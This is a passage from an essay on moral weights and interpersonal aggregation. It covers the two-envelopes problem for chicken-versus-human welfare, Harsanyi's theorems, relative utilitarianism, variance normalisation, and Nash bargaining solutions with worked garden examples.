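That policy matters a lot where evidence is thin. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Brobin's post, found that raising each animal's number of neurons to the power of 0.188 reproduced the book's estimates fairly well. He considered any power from 0 to 2 reasonable. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, so its range would be about 7% of a human's with a power of 0.188, but a millionth with a power of 1. For shrimp, then, the estimate depends much more on the assumed relationship between neurons and feeling than on anything biologists have observed in shrimp.

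### Averaging over two answers

An agent that remains uncertain after looking at the evidence still has to act. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a chicken counts a tenth as much as a human, as Alice believes, or exactly as much, as Bob believes. It seems natural to take the average. If a human is worth 1, a chicken is worth

½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1 = 0.55

The agent could equally have started by making a chicken worth 1. A human is then worth either ten chickens or one, and on average

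½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

If a human is worth 5.5 chickens, a chicken is worth about 0.18 of a human, a third of the first answer of 0.55. Suppose the agent can help either one human or three chickens, and applies its weights to the help. In human units, helping the chickens is worth 1.65 and helping the human is worth 1, but in chicken units, helping the chickens is worth 3 and helping the human is worth 5.5. The two calculations favor opposite choices for any group of two to five chickens.

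The answers differ because each calculation holds something different constant. A human is worth the same in human units whether Alice or Bob is right, but in chicken units a human is worth ten times as much if Alice is right as if Bob is. The stakes are therefore higher under Alice's hypothesis, which gives it more influence on the average. This has the same effect as changing the probabilities: an agent that kept to human units but thought Alice ten times as likely to be right as Bob would value a chicken at (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1) / 11, which is again 0.18.

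Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which a person seems to gain by swapping one sealed envelope of money for another, whichever they hold first. MichaelStJules (2024), in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, quotes a more extreme case from Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count 1% as much as a human or not at all. In human units, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, which favours helping 300,000 chickens over helping 1,000 humans. In chicken units, a human is worth 100 chickens on one hypothesis and infinitely many on the other. The average is then infinite, which favours helping the humans however many chickens there are.

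A third option for an agent dividing control is to average the shares that each hypothesis recommends, as Alice and Bob did with their proposals. This keeps the total amount of control constant.

| Held constant | Value of a chicken, relative to a human | Control for each human | Control for each chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of a human | 0.55 | 32.3% | 17.7% |
| The value of a chicken | 0.18 | 42.3% | 7.7% |
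| The total amount of control | 0.42 | 35.2% | 14.8% |

The third method has some merit for control, because there is only one world to divide and whatever one member gets, the others lose. It makes less sense for welfare, because humans do not feel less if chickens turn out to feel more than anyone thought.

The agent could also use the geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root. This values a chicken at 0.32 of a human in either unit. But if there is any chance that chickens count for nothing, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the other hypotheses imply. Consistency between units is a weak reason to accept this result.

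### Whose experience sets the unit

MichaelStJules, who helped with the Rethink Priorities project, argues that the value of human welfare is the right thing to hold constant. People know how bad pain is from feeling it, before they have any theory of what it is. Nobody would conclude that a burn matters less on learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons and not 100 billion. People do not know how closely a chicken's experience resembles theirs, so on this account they are uncertain about chickens, not about the value of human welfare. Someone who discovers that ice is water learns that there is more water in the world than they thought, but does not have to revise the value of the water they already had. Similarly, discovering that chickens suffer as humans do would increase the amount of suffering a person knew about without changing how bad human suffering is.

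If this is right, an agent that is unsure about chickens should use 0.55 rather than 0.18. The human unit therefore does not favour humans in its results, since it gives the chicken three times the weight the chicken unit does. MichaelStJules also shows that chickens can keep a substantial weight when the human's value is also uncertain. Let H and C be the values of a human and a chicken, measured against some particular human experience. Suppose that for every level x, the chance that C is at least x/100 is at least half the chance that H is at least x. Then the average of C must be at least 0.5 × 1/100, or 0.5%, of the average of H. To give chickens almost no weight, an agent would have to be very confident that whatever makes humans matter is either absent or extremely weak in chickens.

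The rule is less clearly impartial. Suppose humans meet aliens with their own kind of suffering, and both species think it is equally likely to matter half as much as the human kind or twice as much. Humans, using their own experience as the unit, would count an alien as 1.25 humans. Aliens, using theirs, would count a human as 1.25 aliens. The two species would disagree about whom to help, each putting the other first, even though they had the same probabilities and the same concern for everyone. MichaelStJules replies that they do not have quite the same facts, because neither knows what it is like to be the other.

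That explains the disagreement but doesn't help anyone settle it on behalf of both species. The rule "start from your own experience" is neutral in the sense that anyone can follow it. But the weights it produces depend on who applies it, and a correct weighting was supposed to be the same for everyone.

The argument also covers only some kinds of uncertainty. If Alice and Bob agree that suffering is what matters but are unsure how much chickens suffer, they can hold human suffering constant. But in the original example, Alice gives weight to intelligence and Bob to the capacity to suffer. An agent that cannot decide between those principles is unsure why humans matter, so it has no single human experience to use as the unit. MichaelStJules accepts that similar problems arise between Kant's ethics, which restricts direct duties to rational beings, and animal-friendly versions of it. They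 even arise within one person's life. If a severe pain might matter half as much as a frustrated ambition or twice as much, averaging the two ratios makes whichever one is not the unit look 25% more important.

For such cases, he suggests calculating weights separately from each starting point, then combining them by a method that needs no common unit. One such method is a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which delegates for each moral view vote or bargain. An agent that sets up this parliament has to decide how many seats each view gets, much as it had to decide how many votes to give Alice, Bob and the chickens.

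### What evidence about minds can settle

Research can change a weighting. If biologists found that chickens lacked some process that every plausible theory requires for pain, both Bob and an agent using Singer's principle would have to give chickens less weight. If they found that a broken leg produced the same reactions in chickens as in humans, and that the same drugs relieved them, anyone who had discounted chickens as unfeeling would have to give them more weight. Such findings could bring the weightings of people with very different values closer together.

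But researchers have to make value judgements before they can turn their observations into a number. Vets can often agree that one kind of housing is worse for hens than another. Fischer, in *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025), explains that the standard tools for assessing animal welfare only rank conditions in this way, without measuring how much worse one is than another. Economists need quantities, so some have converted the rankings. One index scores an animal from 0 to 4 on violations of each of five "freedoms", adds the scores, divides by 15 and subtracts the result from 1. This makes easing a violation from very severe to severe count as much as easing one from moderate to mild, and gives every freedom equal weight. Fischer notes that many designers of the original tools deliberately avoided such steps because they rest on contentious ethical assumptions.

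Surveys of the public may not solve this problem. In the classic experiment that Fischer describes, people said they would pay about the same to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000. Taken literally, their answers imply that each bird in the larger group is worth about a hundredth as much as each bird in the smaller one.

The estimates for chickens rest on similar judgements. Rethink Priorities thinks that giving up hedonism could reduce its estimates for animals by about two-thirds, but not much more. This would lower the median for a chicken from about a third of a human to about a ninth, without any new evidence about chickens. Giving up unitarianism could reduce it further, by a factor nobody knows how to measure. The organisation regards graded status as very hard to defend and points to critical reviews of its most systematic defence, presumably Kagan's. Those reviews may well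 be right, but that depends on philosophical arguments, not on the survey of traits. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* also equates the probability that an animal is sentient with the probability that it matters morally at all. Many people would accept that, but it is an ethical claim too.

Even deciding how many minds to weigh can require a moral judgement. Some philosophers have considered whether a brain contains many overlapping conscious systems, each differing from the next by as little as one neuron. If each system counted separately, and their number grew fast enough with brain size, a single whale could outweigh all living humans. MichaelStJules is fairly confident that a brain would still be conscious with one neuron removed, but he chooses not to count the two versions as two beings. He regards this as a moral decision about how to count, which a brain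 scan could not settle.

Suppose research established that a chicken's welfare range was a third of a human's. Bob could accept the result and still give each chicken a quarter of the world, because he thinks every being that can suffer should have an equal say. The agent that maximised total welfare would give each chicken 5%, and an agent that believed in graded status would give each one less. A realist thinks at most one of these divisions is correct. But the three already agree about what chickens feel, so they would have to settle the matter by moral argument, and whoever was in charge might have to divide the world before they finished.

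## The view that everyone should count equally on a common scale

An agent that has to act before moral disagreements are settled might try to avoid ranking anyone by measuring how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, putting these strengths on a common scale, and adding them with equal weight. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for adding, in 1953 and 1955. If they succeed, an agent with consistent preferences who respects people's unanimous wishes must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, but the arguments do not determine the weights. Later authors have tried to supply equal weights, but their ideas of equality can lead to different choices.

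### From consistent choices to a weighted sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people, a set of outcomes and all the gambles over those outcomes. An observer ranks the gambles on the group's behalf. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions.
- The observer's preferences meet the same conditions.
- If everyone thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, so does the observer. If someone also strictly prefers it, the observer does too. (Economists call this condition Strong Pareto.)

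It follows that the observer ranks gambles by

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where every weight is positive and the constant c makes no difference to the ranking.

Strong Pareto requires the observer to be indifferent whenever everyone else is, so the observer's utility W can depend only on the individual utilities. An even gamble between any two outcomes gives each person, and the observer, the average of their utilities from those outcomes. W must therefore map the average of two sets of individual utilities to the average of the observer's two utilities, which means it has to be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

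Multiplying utilities would break the second premise. If Alice wants red walls and Bob wants blue, either colour gives one of them a utility of 0, so the product is 0. A coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of ½, and the product of these is ¼, so an observer who multiplied would prefer the toss to either result. (The Nash product, a rule from bargaining theory, multiplies people's gains and needs no common scale.) The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this preference can be reasonable, because a toss gives both people a fair chance. Anyone who agrees with him will reject the second premise. Others doubt Strong Pareto, since people may agree on a gamble only because they hold conflicting false beliefs about the odds.

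Someone who accepts all three premises still learns little about the weights. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin explain that without Strong Pareto some weights could be zero or negative, so the observer could ignore a person's gains or count them as losses. The weights are also unique only if, for each person, there is some choice that matters to that person alone. When Alice and Bob want exactly the same things, weights of 1 and 1 lead to the same decisions as weights of 1.9 and 0.1.

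Even where the weights are unique, they depend on the numbers used to represent each person's utilities. Tripling Bob's utilities cuts his weight to a third and leaves the observer's choices the same. Another observer, who thinks Bob matters three times as much as Alice and always chooses blue, also satisfies Harsanyi's premises.

d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an axiom called anonymity. It makes the observer indifferent when people swap utilities, so that 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob is exactly as good as 0 for Alice and 1 for Bob. This rules out favouring Alice by name. But the axiom applies equal weights to whichever utilities the observer starts with, so it does not settle the units.

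### Choosing as if one might be anyone

In his other argument, Harsanyi asks what a rational observer would choose for society given an equal chance of becoming any of its members. He thought this captured the moral point of view, since someone who might be anybody has no reason to favour a particular person. The observer must accept each member's own preferences, so an observer certain of becoming Alice would rank everything as Alice does. Given the usual consistency conditions, the observer then maximises a sum of everyone's utilities.

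John Rawls, who used a similar device, concluded that people would instead try to make the worst position as good as possible. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 0.9 and 0.2, while another gives both 0.5. Harsanyi's observer prefers the first policy because its average is higher (0.55 versus 0.5), while Rawls's prefers the second because its worst-off person has more (0.5 versus 0.2).

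The argument again leaves open how to compare one person's gains with another's. An observer who might be Alice or Bob knows that Alice prefers red walls and Bob prefers blue. To choose a colour, the observer must also decide whether Alice's gain from red is larger than Bob's gain from blue. Accepting each person's preferences does not settle this, because it only tells the observer how to rank outcomes as Alice and how to rank them as Bob. Two observers could both accept everyone's preferences and still choose different colours.

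### Whether the numbers measure well-being

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism even in a weighted form. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe choices between gambles. Suppose some outcome takes Alice 49% of the way from her worst level of well-being to her best. If she is cautious, she might find it as good as a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst. On a scale from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best, her utility for it is 0.7, although her well-being is 0.49.

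Bob has the same attitude to risk. The first policy gives both of them this middling outcome, and the second gives one of them the best outcome and the other the worst. Harsanyi's observer weights their utilities equally and adds them, and so prefers the first policy, with a total of 1.4 against 1. A utilitarian who adds well-being prefers the second, with a total of 1 against 0.98.

Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017) that the objection assumes a more definite idea of well-being than anyone had. People can agree about which of two cubic packages is bigger, she notes, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, face area or volume. Similarly, she argues, before decision theory existed people could agree about which lives went better, but their use of the word "well-being" did not settle how much better. Harsanyi was therefore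 free to make the word more precise by tying it to choices between gambles, just as physicists could decide which of two quantities to call "mass" after relativity distinguished them.

One could also measure well-being by counting the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, or by looking for a natural unit in the brain. Greaves doubts that either would track how much a change matters, whereas judgements about gambles are guaranteed to have some connection to it. That seems right for people who can reflect on risks to their own lives. But judgements about gambles help little with estimates of how much a chicken can feel, which assume that experiences have some intensity regardless of what gambles the animal would accept.

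Greaves deliberately leaves aside the exchange rate between different people's welfare, and accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism. Even if Greaves is right that the value of Alice's middling outcome is 0.7 of the way from her worst to her best, an observer still has to decide how Alice's whole range compares with Bob's.

### A scale from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism gives everyone's scale the same range, with 0 for the person's worst option and 1 for their best. It places the other options on that scale according to the person's choices between gambles, then adds everyone's scores with equal weights.

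In 1999 Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms, a short list of reasonable demands that the economist had proved no voting rule can meet. Arrow required society's ranking of two options to ignore what people think of any others. Dhillon and Mertens require this only when the other options are redundant, meaning that everyone finds each of them equivalent to some gamble over the rest. A redundant option can't be better than anyone's best or worse than anyone's worst, so adding one doesn't change the 0–1 scale. They also require anonymity. Their other axioms roughly require society to have no preferences when nobody does, to avoid systematically opposing the only person who cares, and to respond in the right direction when people's preferences change.

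In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. They match each gamble to an equally good lottery between a person's best and worst outcomes. The strength of the person's preference between two gambles is the difference between the two lotteries' chances of the best outcome. If those chances are 70% and 20%, the strength is 0.5. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the observer must be indifferent too.

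Equal weights follow quickly. Harsanyi's theorem says that the observer maximises a weighted sum. Suppose Alice would gain 0.5 from a change, Bob would lose 0.5, and nobody else minds. The axiom makes the observer indifferent, so

0.5 × w(Alice) − 0.5 × w(Bob) = 0

and the two weights must be the same. Karni and Weymark prove that such a conflict exists for any two people, as long as each person has some pair of gambles about which nobody else cares. One can mix the pairs that concern Alice alone and Bob alone until the gain and the loss match.

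The axiom can produce equal weights only because the scale has already made Alice's 0.5 equal to Bob's. Karni and Weymark say that using the 0–1 scale to compare people is a normative judgement. They treat individuals "as if they all have the same capacities for achieving well-being", whether or not they do. They follow Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rested on ethical principle, not scientific proof.

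They also give reasons for measuring strength by probabilities. It seems natural, it simplifies the calculations, and it keeps two equally strong claims equally strong when the options are diluted into gambles. They concede that all these arguments are contentious, and they do not claim to have a compelling case for using the rule to make collective decisions.

Equal capacity is attractive as a view about fairness because it prevents someone from gaining influence by having, or claiming to have, unusually intense feelings. But it also gives a person who would be almost equally content with any outcome as much influence as someone for whom the outcomes range from misery to joy. It also ignores any difference in how much the two humans and two chickens can feel. If welfare rises with the square root of resources and nobody makes gifts, the 0–1 scale gives each member a quarter of the world,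 even if a chicken gets only a third as much welfare as a human from the same resources. Adding welfare directly on that assumption gave each chicken 5%. So an agent using the supposedly common scale ends up with Bob's weights again.

### Equal say

Giving everyone's utilities the same range is only one way to count people equally. Suppose Priya and Tom are choosing between four plans for a shared garden. Priya gives plans A, B, C and D utilities of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and Tom gives them 0, 1, 1 and 0. On the 0–1 scale, A scores 1 + 0 = 1 and B scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so B wins.

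Variance normalisation instead gives everyone's utilities the same standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Priya's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.42, and Tom's have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each person's utilities by their own standard deviation gives A a score of 1/0.42 = 2.38 and B a score of 0.1/0.42 + 1/0.5 = 2.24, so A wins. Priya's scale is stretched more than Tom's because three of her four utilities are close together.

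| What the scale makes equal for everyone | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distance from worst to best | 1.00 | 1.10 | B |
| The variance | 2.38 | 2.24 | A |
| The average distance from the median | 3.64 | 2.36 | A |
| The average gap between two options | 1.94 | 1.69 | A |
| The sum of all utilities, with the worst at 0 | 0.91 | 0.59 | A |

Sen suggested the last of these scales in 1970 to show that the 0–1 scale was not the only one that could be defended as fair. But it has an odd bias. If Priya's preferences were reversed, the gaps between her options would stay the same size, but on this scale the distance from her worst option to her best would shrink from 0.91 to 0.34. She would lose more than half of her influence because she intensely disliked one plan instead of intensely liking one.

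MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reject Sen's scale for this reason and tentatively defend variance normalisation. They mostly discuss how someone who is unsure which moral theory is true should combine the recommendations of several, but they think their arguments also bear on combining different people's preferences. Their guiding idea is the principle of equal say, which holds that theories the person finds equally likely should have equal influence over the decision.

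They object to the 0–1 scale because it uses only the extremes of each theory. They imagine Sophie, who gives a 1% chance to an absolutist theory on which almost every action is either permissible or forbidden. She gives the other 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Putting both theories on a 0–1 scale makes the lie as bad under absolutism as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism. Sophie would have to tell the truth, even though she is nearly sure that she should lie.

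The same problem can arise between people. Someone who sorts all outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable will have strong preferences in many everyday choices. If someone else can imagine a few extremely good or bad outcomes, those will take up nearly all of their 0–1 scale and leave them little influence over ordinary choices.

MacAskill and his colleagues define an equal say precisely in two ways. One uses the distance between a person's utilities and complete indifference, since someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the choice. Priya's four utilities are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. The nearest point of complete indifference gives every plan 0.275, and the straight-line distance to it is 0.84. For Tom the distance is 1. To give them an equal say, we multiply Priya's utilities by 1.19 and leave Tom's unchanged. A then scores 1.19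 and B scores 1.12, which is the same result as before in different units.

But there are other ways to measure distance. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, both of them are already 0.5 from indifference, and equal say leads back to the 0–1 scale. If it means the sum of the gaps, equal say leads to scaling by the average distance from the median. MacAskill and his colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats every direction alike, though they acknowledge that the choice may be a matter of mathematical taste.

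Their other argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose nobody knows what everyone else wants, and one person gets slightly more influence. The chance that this switches the decision from one option to another is proportional to the gap between how much that person values the two options, and so is the benefit to them if it does. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and making the total of these squares equal for everyone gives variance normalisation. If only the chance of changing the decision counts, and not the benefit, the average gap between options should be equal for everyone instead.

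Variance normalisation is the only scale supported by both arguments, which is why MacAskill and his colleagues favour it. This advantage is modest, because each argument supports a different scale once one of its assumptions changes. MacAskill and his colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how moral theories really compare, and they consider the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. That objection has much less force when the scale is applied to people. If Priya always loses to Tom because of the scale, she has been treated unfairly in a way that a theory such as utilitarianism cannot be.

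Both scales apply the same rule to everyone regardless of who they are, so both have neutrality of treatment. But Tom does better on one and Priya on the other. If either of them chooses the scale after seeing the plans, they can pick a rule that is impartial in form and still gives them what they want.

### How the list of options changes the result

Whoever draws up the list of plans has a similar power. Suppose someone proposes a fifth plan, E, which Priya finds as bad as C and D. Tom finds it so bad that A and D now lie halfway between his worst plan and his best. On the new 0–1 scale, Tom gives A and D 0.5, B and C 1, and E 0. Priya's numbers do not change. A now scores 1.5 and B scores 1.1, so A wins. Priya therefore gains from having E on the list, even though nobody wants it.

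Karni and Weymark accept that such reversals are arguably an unsatisfactory feature of relative utilitarianism. Variance normalisation can reverse its result even when the new option is redundant. If someone adds a second plan that Priya and Tom both find as good as A, the spread of Priya's utilities grows and the spread of Tom's shrinks slightly. A's score falls to 2.11 and B's rises to 2.25, so B now wins. The 0–1 scale picks B with or without the duplicate.

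Setting a new scale for each decision can also produce cycles. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example with three moral theories, which works equally well with ten people:

| Number of people | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When there are only two options, every scale in the garden example gives each person the same gap between the options, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Y beats X by seven to three, Z beats Y by seven to three, and X beats Z by six to four. Someone who can arrange two successive votes can therefore get any of the three options. To get X, for example, they would hold the vote between Y and Z first, then put Z, the winner, against X.

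Using a single scale for all decisions removes the cycle. If everyone keeps the utilities in the table, X totals 9, Y totals 10 and Z totals 11, so Z beats either of the others whether or not the third is available. A fixed scale also allows a decision to matter more to some people than to others. For these reasons MacAskill and his colleagues prefer to normalise across every set of options the decision-maker might face.

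To do this, the decision-maker needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities assigned to the options before seeing any evidence about which will come up. The prior can determine which plan wins. If the four original garden plans are equally likely, equal variance favours A. If A has a probability of 40% and the others have 20% each, the calculation is the same as when A had a twin, and B wins. Priya and Tom might have different priors. MacAskill and his colleagues reply that combining people's preferences already requires a single set of probabilities, because when people disagree about the odds, it can be impossible for society to be consistent and also respect unanimous preferences. That may be so, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, and those probabilities now affect how much each person counts as well as what the group expects to happen.

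### Losing by every standard

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) argues that setting a new scale for each decision has a worse consequence than cycles. He imagines a person who finds two moral theories equally likely and knows that a new argument will soon make one of them more likely. Suppose that theory's probability will rise to 60%. The person will then have to choose between a risky option, worth 5 according to the more likely theory and 1 according to the other, and a safe option worth 4 according to both.

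With two options, the 0–1 scale and equal variance both ignore how much is at stake, so they select whichever option ranks highest under the more probable theory, which is the risky one each time. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it and a 40% chance that it will favour the other. The expected value of always taking the risk is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and by symmetry it is the same if the second theory is true. Always choosing safety is worth 4 either way. Both methods therefore lead the person to follow a policy that is worse under either theory, even though the person is certain that one of the theories is right.

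Gustafsson's argument is about theories, but something similar can happen to people. Suppose five people make a separate decision on each of five projects. Each project gives three of them a gain of 1 and the other two a loss of 3, and everyone gains from three projects and loses from two. Scaling within each decision makes all the gains and losses the same size, so every project passes by three to two. Each person ends up with 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3, so they would all have been better off rejecting every project, even though no single decision went against a unanimous preference.

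Scaling across all five decisions avoids this, because the losses from each project then outweigh the gains. Gustafsson objects to this kind of solution. If the scale has to cover every possible option, some theories have no best or worst option, and their variance may be undefined. A prior over options can solve that problem, but he sees no reason why what someone should do today would depend on probabilities they held before they had any evidence. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that if the scale changed with the evidence, people would make choices they knew they would later regret. This is a good reason to keep the scale fixed, but it does not show that the original prior is the right way to fix it.

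The five people could also agree at the start to vote on the projects as a package and keep to the result. Gustafsson rejects the equivalent plan for moral theories, partly because anyone following it would have to ignore moral evidence that arrived later. That objection has less force here, since the five people learn nothing new between votes. He also objects that options which are no longer available should not affect what someone ought to do now. A group that had settled four projects might reasonably ask why those four still mattered when deciding the fifth. One answer is that they had promised each other to treat the five as a package, but this makes the weights terms of an agreement.

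Gustafsson ends by suggesting that fixed exchange rates between moral theories may be the best available approach, even if they are arbitrary. Someone who maximises expected value and never changes the rates will avoid both of the problems he describes. Applied to people instead of theories, fixed rates give Harsanyi's weighted sum. An observer who counted Tom three times as much as Priya in every decision would never choose in a cycle, or leave everyone worse off by their own standards by approving all five projects. Consistency is therefore a reason to keep the weights fixed, but not a reason to give Priya as much weight as Tom. To argue for equal weight, she has to appeal to fairness and say whether it requires equal ranges, equal variance or something else.

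## The view that weights should come out of an agreement

Priya and Tom could also stop looking for the right scale and negotiate instead. Contractualists hold that a rule is fair if the people who live under it could agree to it. On this view, nobody has to judge from outside how much Priya's wishes count against Tom's. Each compares a proposal with what would happen if the talks failed, and can refuse anything worse. If they settle on a plan, both have accepted whatever weights it implies.

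Since people seldom hold such talks, contractualists usually ask what people would agree to under suitable conditions. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Applying that test requires judgement and doesn't produce a number, whereas bargaining theory, a part of economics, can produce one if someone can specify what each party wants and what it would get without a deal.

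### Multiplying gains

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard rule in 1950. For each possible outcome, one works out how much each party gains over the disagreement point and multiplies the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here dᵢ is party *i*'s utility at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product, among those that leave neither party worse off than without a deal. The parties may also agree on a lottery.

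Priya gave the garden plans A, B, C and D utilities of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and Tom gave them 0, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the garden will follow plan D if they fail to agree, which gives both a default utility of 0. The product of their gains over the default is then 0.1 for plan B and 0 for each of the others. A lottery that picks A with probability *p* and B otherwise has a product of (0.1 + 0.9p) × (1 − p), which is largest when p = 4/9. Priya then expects 0.5 and Tom about 0.56, for a product of about 0.28, higher than plan B's. Plan B won on the 0–1 scale and plan A won under equal variance, while the bargain gives A a 44% chance and B a 56% chance.

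Multiplying all of Priya's utilities by 100 makes every product 100 times larger, so the same lottery still has the largest product. Priya therefore gains nothing by claiming to feel everything more strongly, even if the claim is true. If one added the utilities instead, the same multiplication would switch the choice from B to A.

She can still gain by misreporting how her options compare. If she claims that B is worth 0 to her, the product becomes p × (1 − p), and A's chance rises to 50%. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on LessWrong, notes that no method of this general kind is immune to lying unless it makes one party a dictator.

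Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: no available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of someone's utilities makes no difference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties did not choose makes no difference, as long as the disagreement point stays where it is.

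The garden example shows why these conditions are enough. If we double Priya's utilities and multiply Tom's by 1.8, the lottery is worth 1 to each of them. A is then worth 2 to Priya and 0 to Tom, B is worth 0.2 to Priya and 1.8 to Tom, and no available outcome has a total above 2. In a larger problem where they could divide a total of 2 in any way they liked, their positions would be identical, so efficiency and symmetry would require 1 each. The garden problem has fewer options, but they include the lottery worth 1 each, so independence requires Priya and Tom to choose it. By scale invariance, the same lottery is the solution under their original utilities.

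The multipliers of 2 and 1.8 are the weights that come out of the agreement. An observer who weighted utilities this way and added them up would score A, B and every lottery between them at 2, above C and D. But the observer could not have known the weights in advance, because they depend on the options and on the disagreement point.

If the lottery picks A, Tom gets nothing and the product falls to zero, so drawing again would be better under the rule. The two must therefore commit to the result before the draw.

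### A rival rule and an argument for averaging

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply Nash's rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They think the independence condition is open to question. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that the best result a party could hope for affects what it can reasonably demand, even if nobody expects the party to get it.

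Suppose Alice and Bob divide one unit, both with defaults of 0, but Bob has no use for more than half. Nash's rule still gives them half each, because an equal split remains available. Alice can object that Bob gets all he can use while she gets only half of what she can use. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that meets this objection by giving each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so Alice gets two-thirds and Bob gets one-third. Bob can object in turn that he has lost a sixth of the unit because he could not use shares that he was never going to receive. Neither rule needs a common scale, so the choice between them depends on whether the most each party could have gained should affect the split.

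Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, gives a different defence of Nash's rule. He considers a utilitarian who, like Harsanyi's observer, maximises average utility, and an egalitarian who, like Rawls's, maximises the lowest utility. Both need a scale for each person's utilities. The utilitarian also needs a probability of being each person, and the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person. A bad scale can lead either method to favour one person almost exclusively. If the Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units from every cookie, the utilitarian gives him nearly everything. If even the best world gives Oscar the Grouch only a minuscule fraction of a unit, the egalitarian devotes nearly everything to him.

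Garrabrant thinks people have some idea of how to set the probabilities and the zero points, but very little idea of how to set the scales. He proves that once the first two are set, some scale makes the utilitarian and the egalitarian choose the same outcome, and that the Nash solution is such an outcome. In the garden example, this is the scale that made the lottery worth 1 to each person. On that scale, no other choice has a higher total or gives the worse-off person more.

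Garrabrant calls this approach geometric rationality. The geometric mean of *n* gains is the *n*th root of their product, so maximising the product also maximises the mean. If the chances of being each person are unequal, one raises each gain to the power of the chance of being that person before multiplying. The geometric mean is zero whenever anyone gains nothing, so no benefit to the others can make up for leaving one person at the disagreement point. This gives everyone strong protection, but only relative to the disagreement point, which Garrabrant takes as given in his proof.

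### What happens without a deal

As in the earlier example of Alice and Bob dividing 100 units, moving the disagreement point can favour someone as effectively as changing a weight. Call what each person would have without a deal their default. If each values a share in proportion to its size, Nash's rule gives them half each when both defaults are 0. If Bob's default is 0.4 of the total, Alice's share *x* maximises x × (0.6 − x), so she gets 0.3 and he gets 0.7. In general Alice gets (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ is her default and d₂ is his. Every extra unit in Bob's default moves half a unit from her to him.

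The weighted version of the rule, which raises each gain to a power, gives the same result with defaults of 0 and powers of 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who saw only the final division could not tell whether Bob had more weight or a better default.

The fallback can even matter more than the weights. Suppose two parties disagree about a single choice, and one party's gain is raised to the power 0.99 and the other's to the power 0.01. A formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive implies that the second party gets its way completely if a breakdown would be no worse for it than losing, and would be worse for the first party than losing by more than 99 times what that party has at stake in the choice.

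The garden has several plausible defaults, and the same rule applied to the same preferences gives a different result for nearly every one:

| What happens if Priya and Tom do not agree | Chance of plan A |
|---|---|
| Tom decides, and picks B | 0% |
| The garden follows plan D | 44% |
| One of them, chosen at random, decides | 50% |
| Each gets their worst plan, with E on the list | 94% |
| Priya decides, and picks A | 100% |

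The first and last rows use present power as the default. Whoever controls the garden already has their favourite plan, so they have no reason to accept another. This default may predict well what self-interested people would do. Economists have also derived the Nash solution from a model in which bargainers take turns making offers, and the default in that model is whatever the parties would really get without an agreement. But treating present power as a fair default assumes that people are entitled to whatever power they happen to have.

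In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to keep the realism without rewarding force. He excludes from the starting point any advantages that people gained by making others worse off, so Tom could not rely on controlling the garden if he had driven Priya out of it. But the parties would then have to agree on what Priya was entitled to before Tom arrived.

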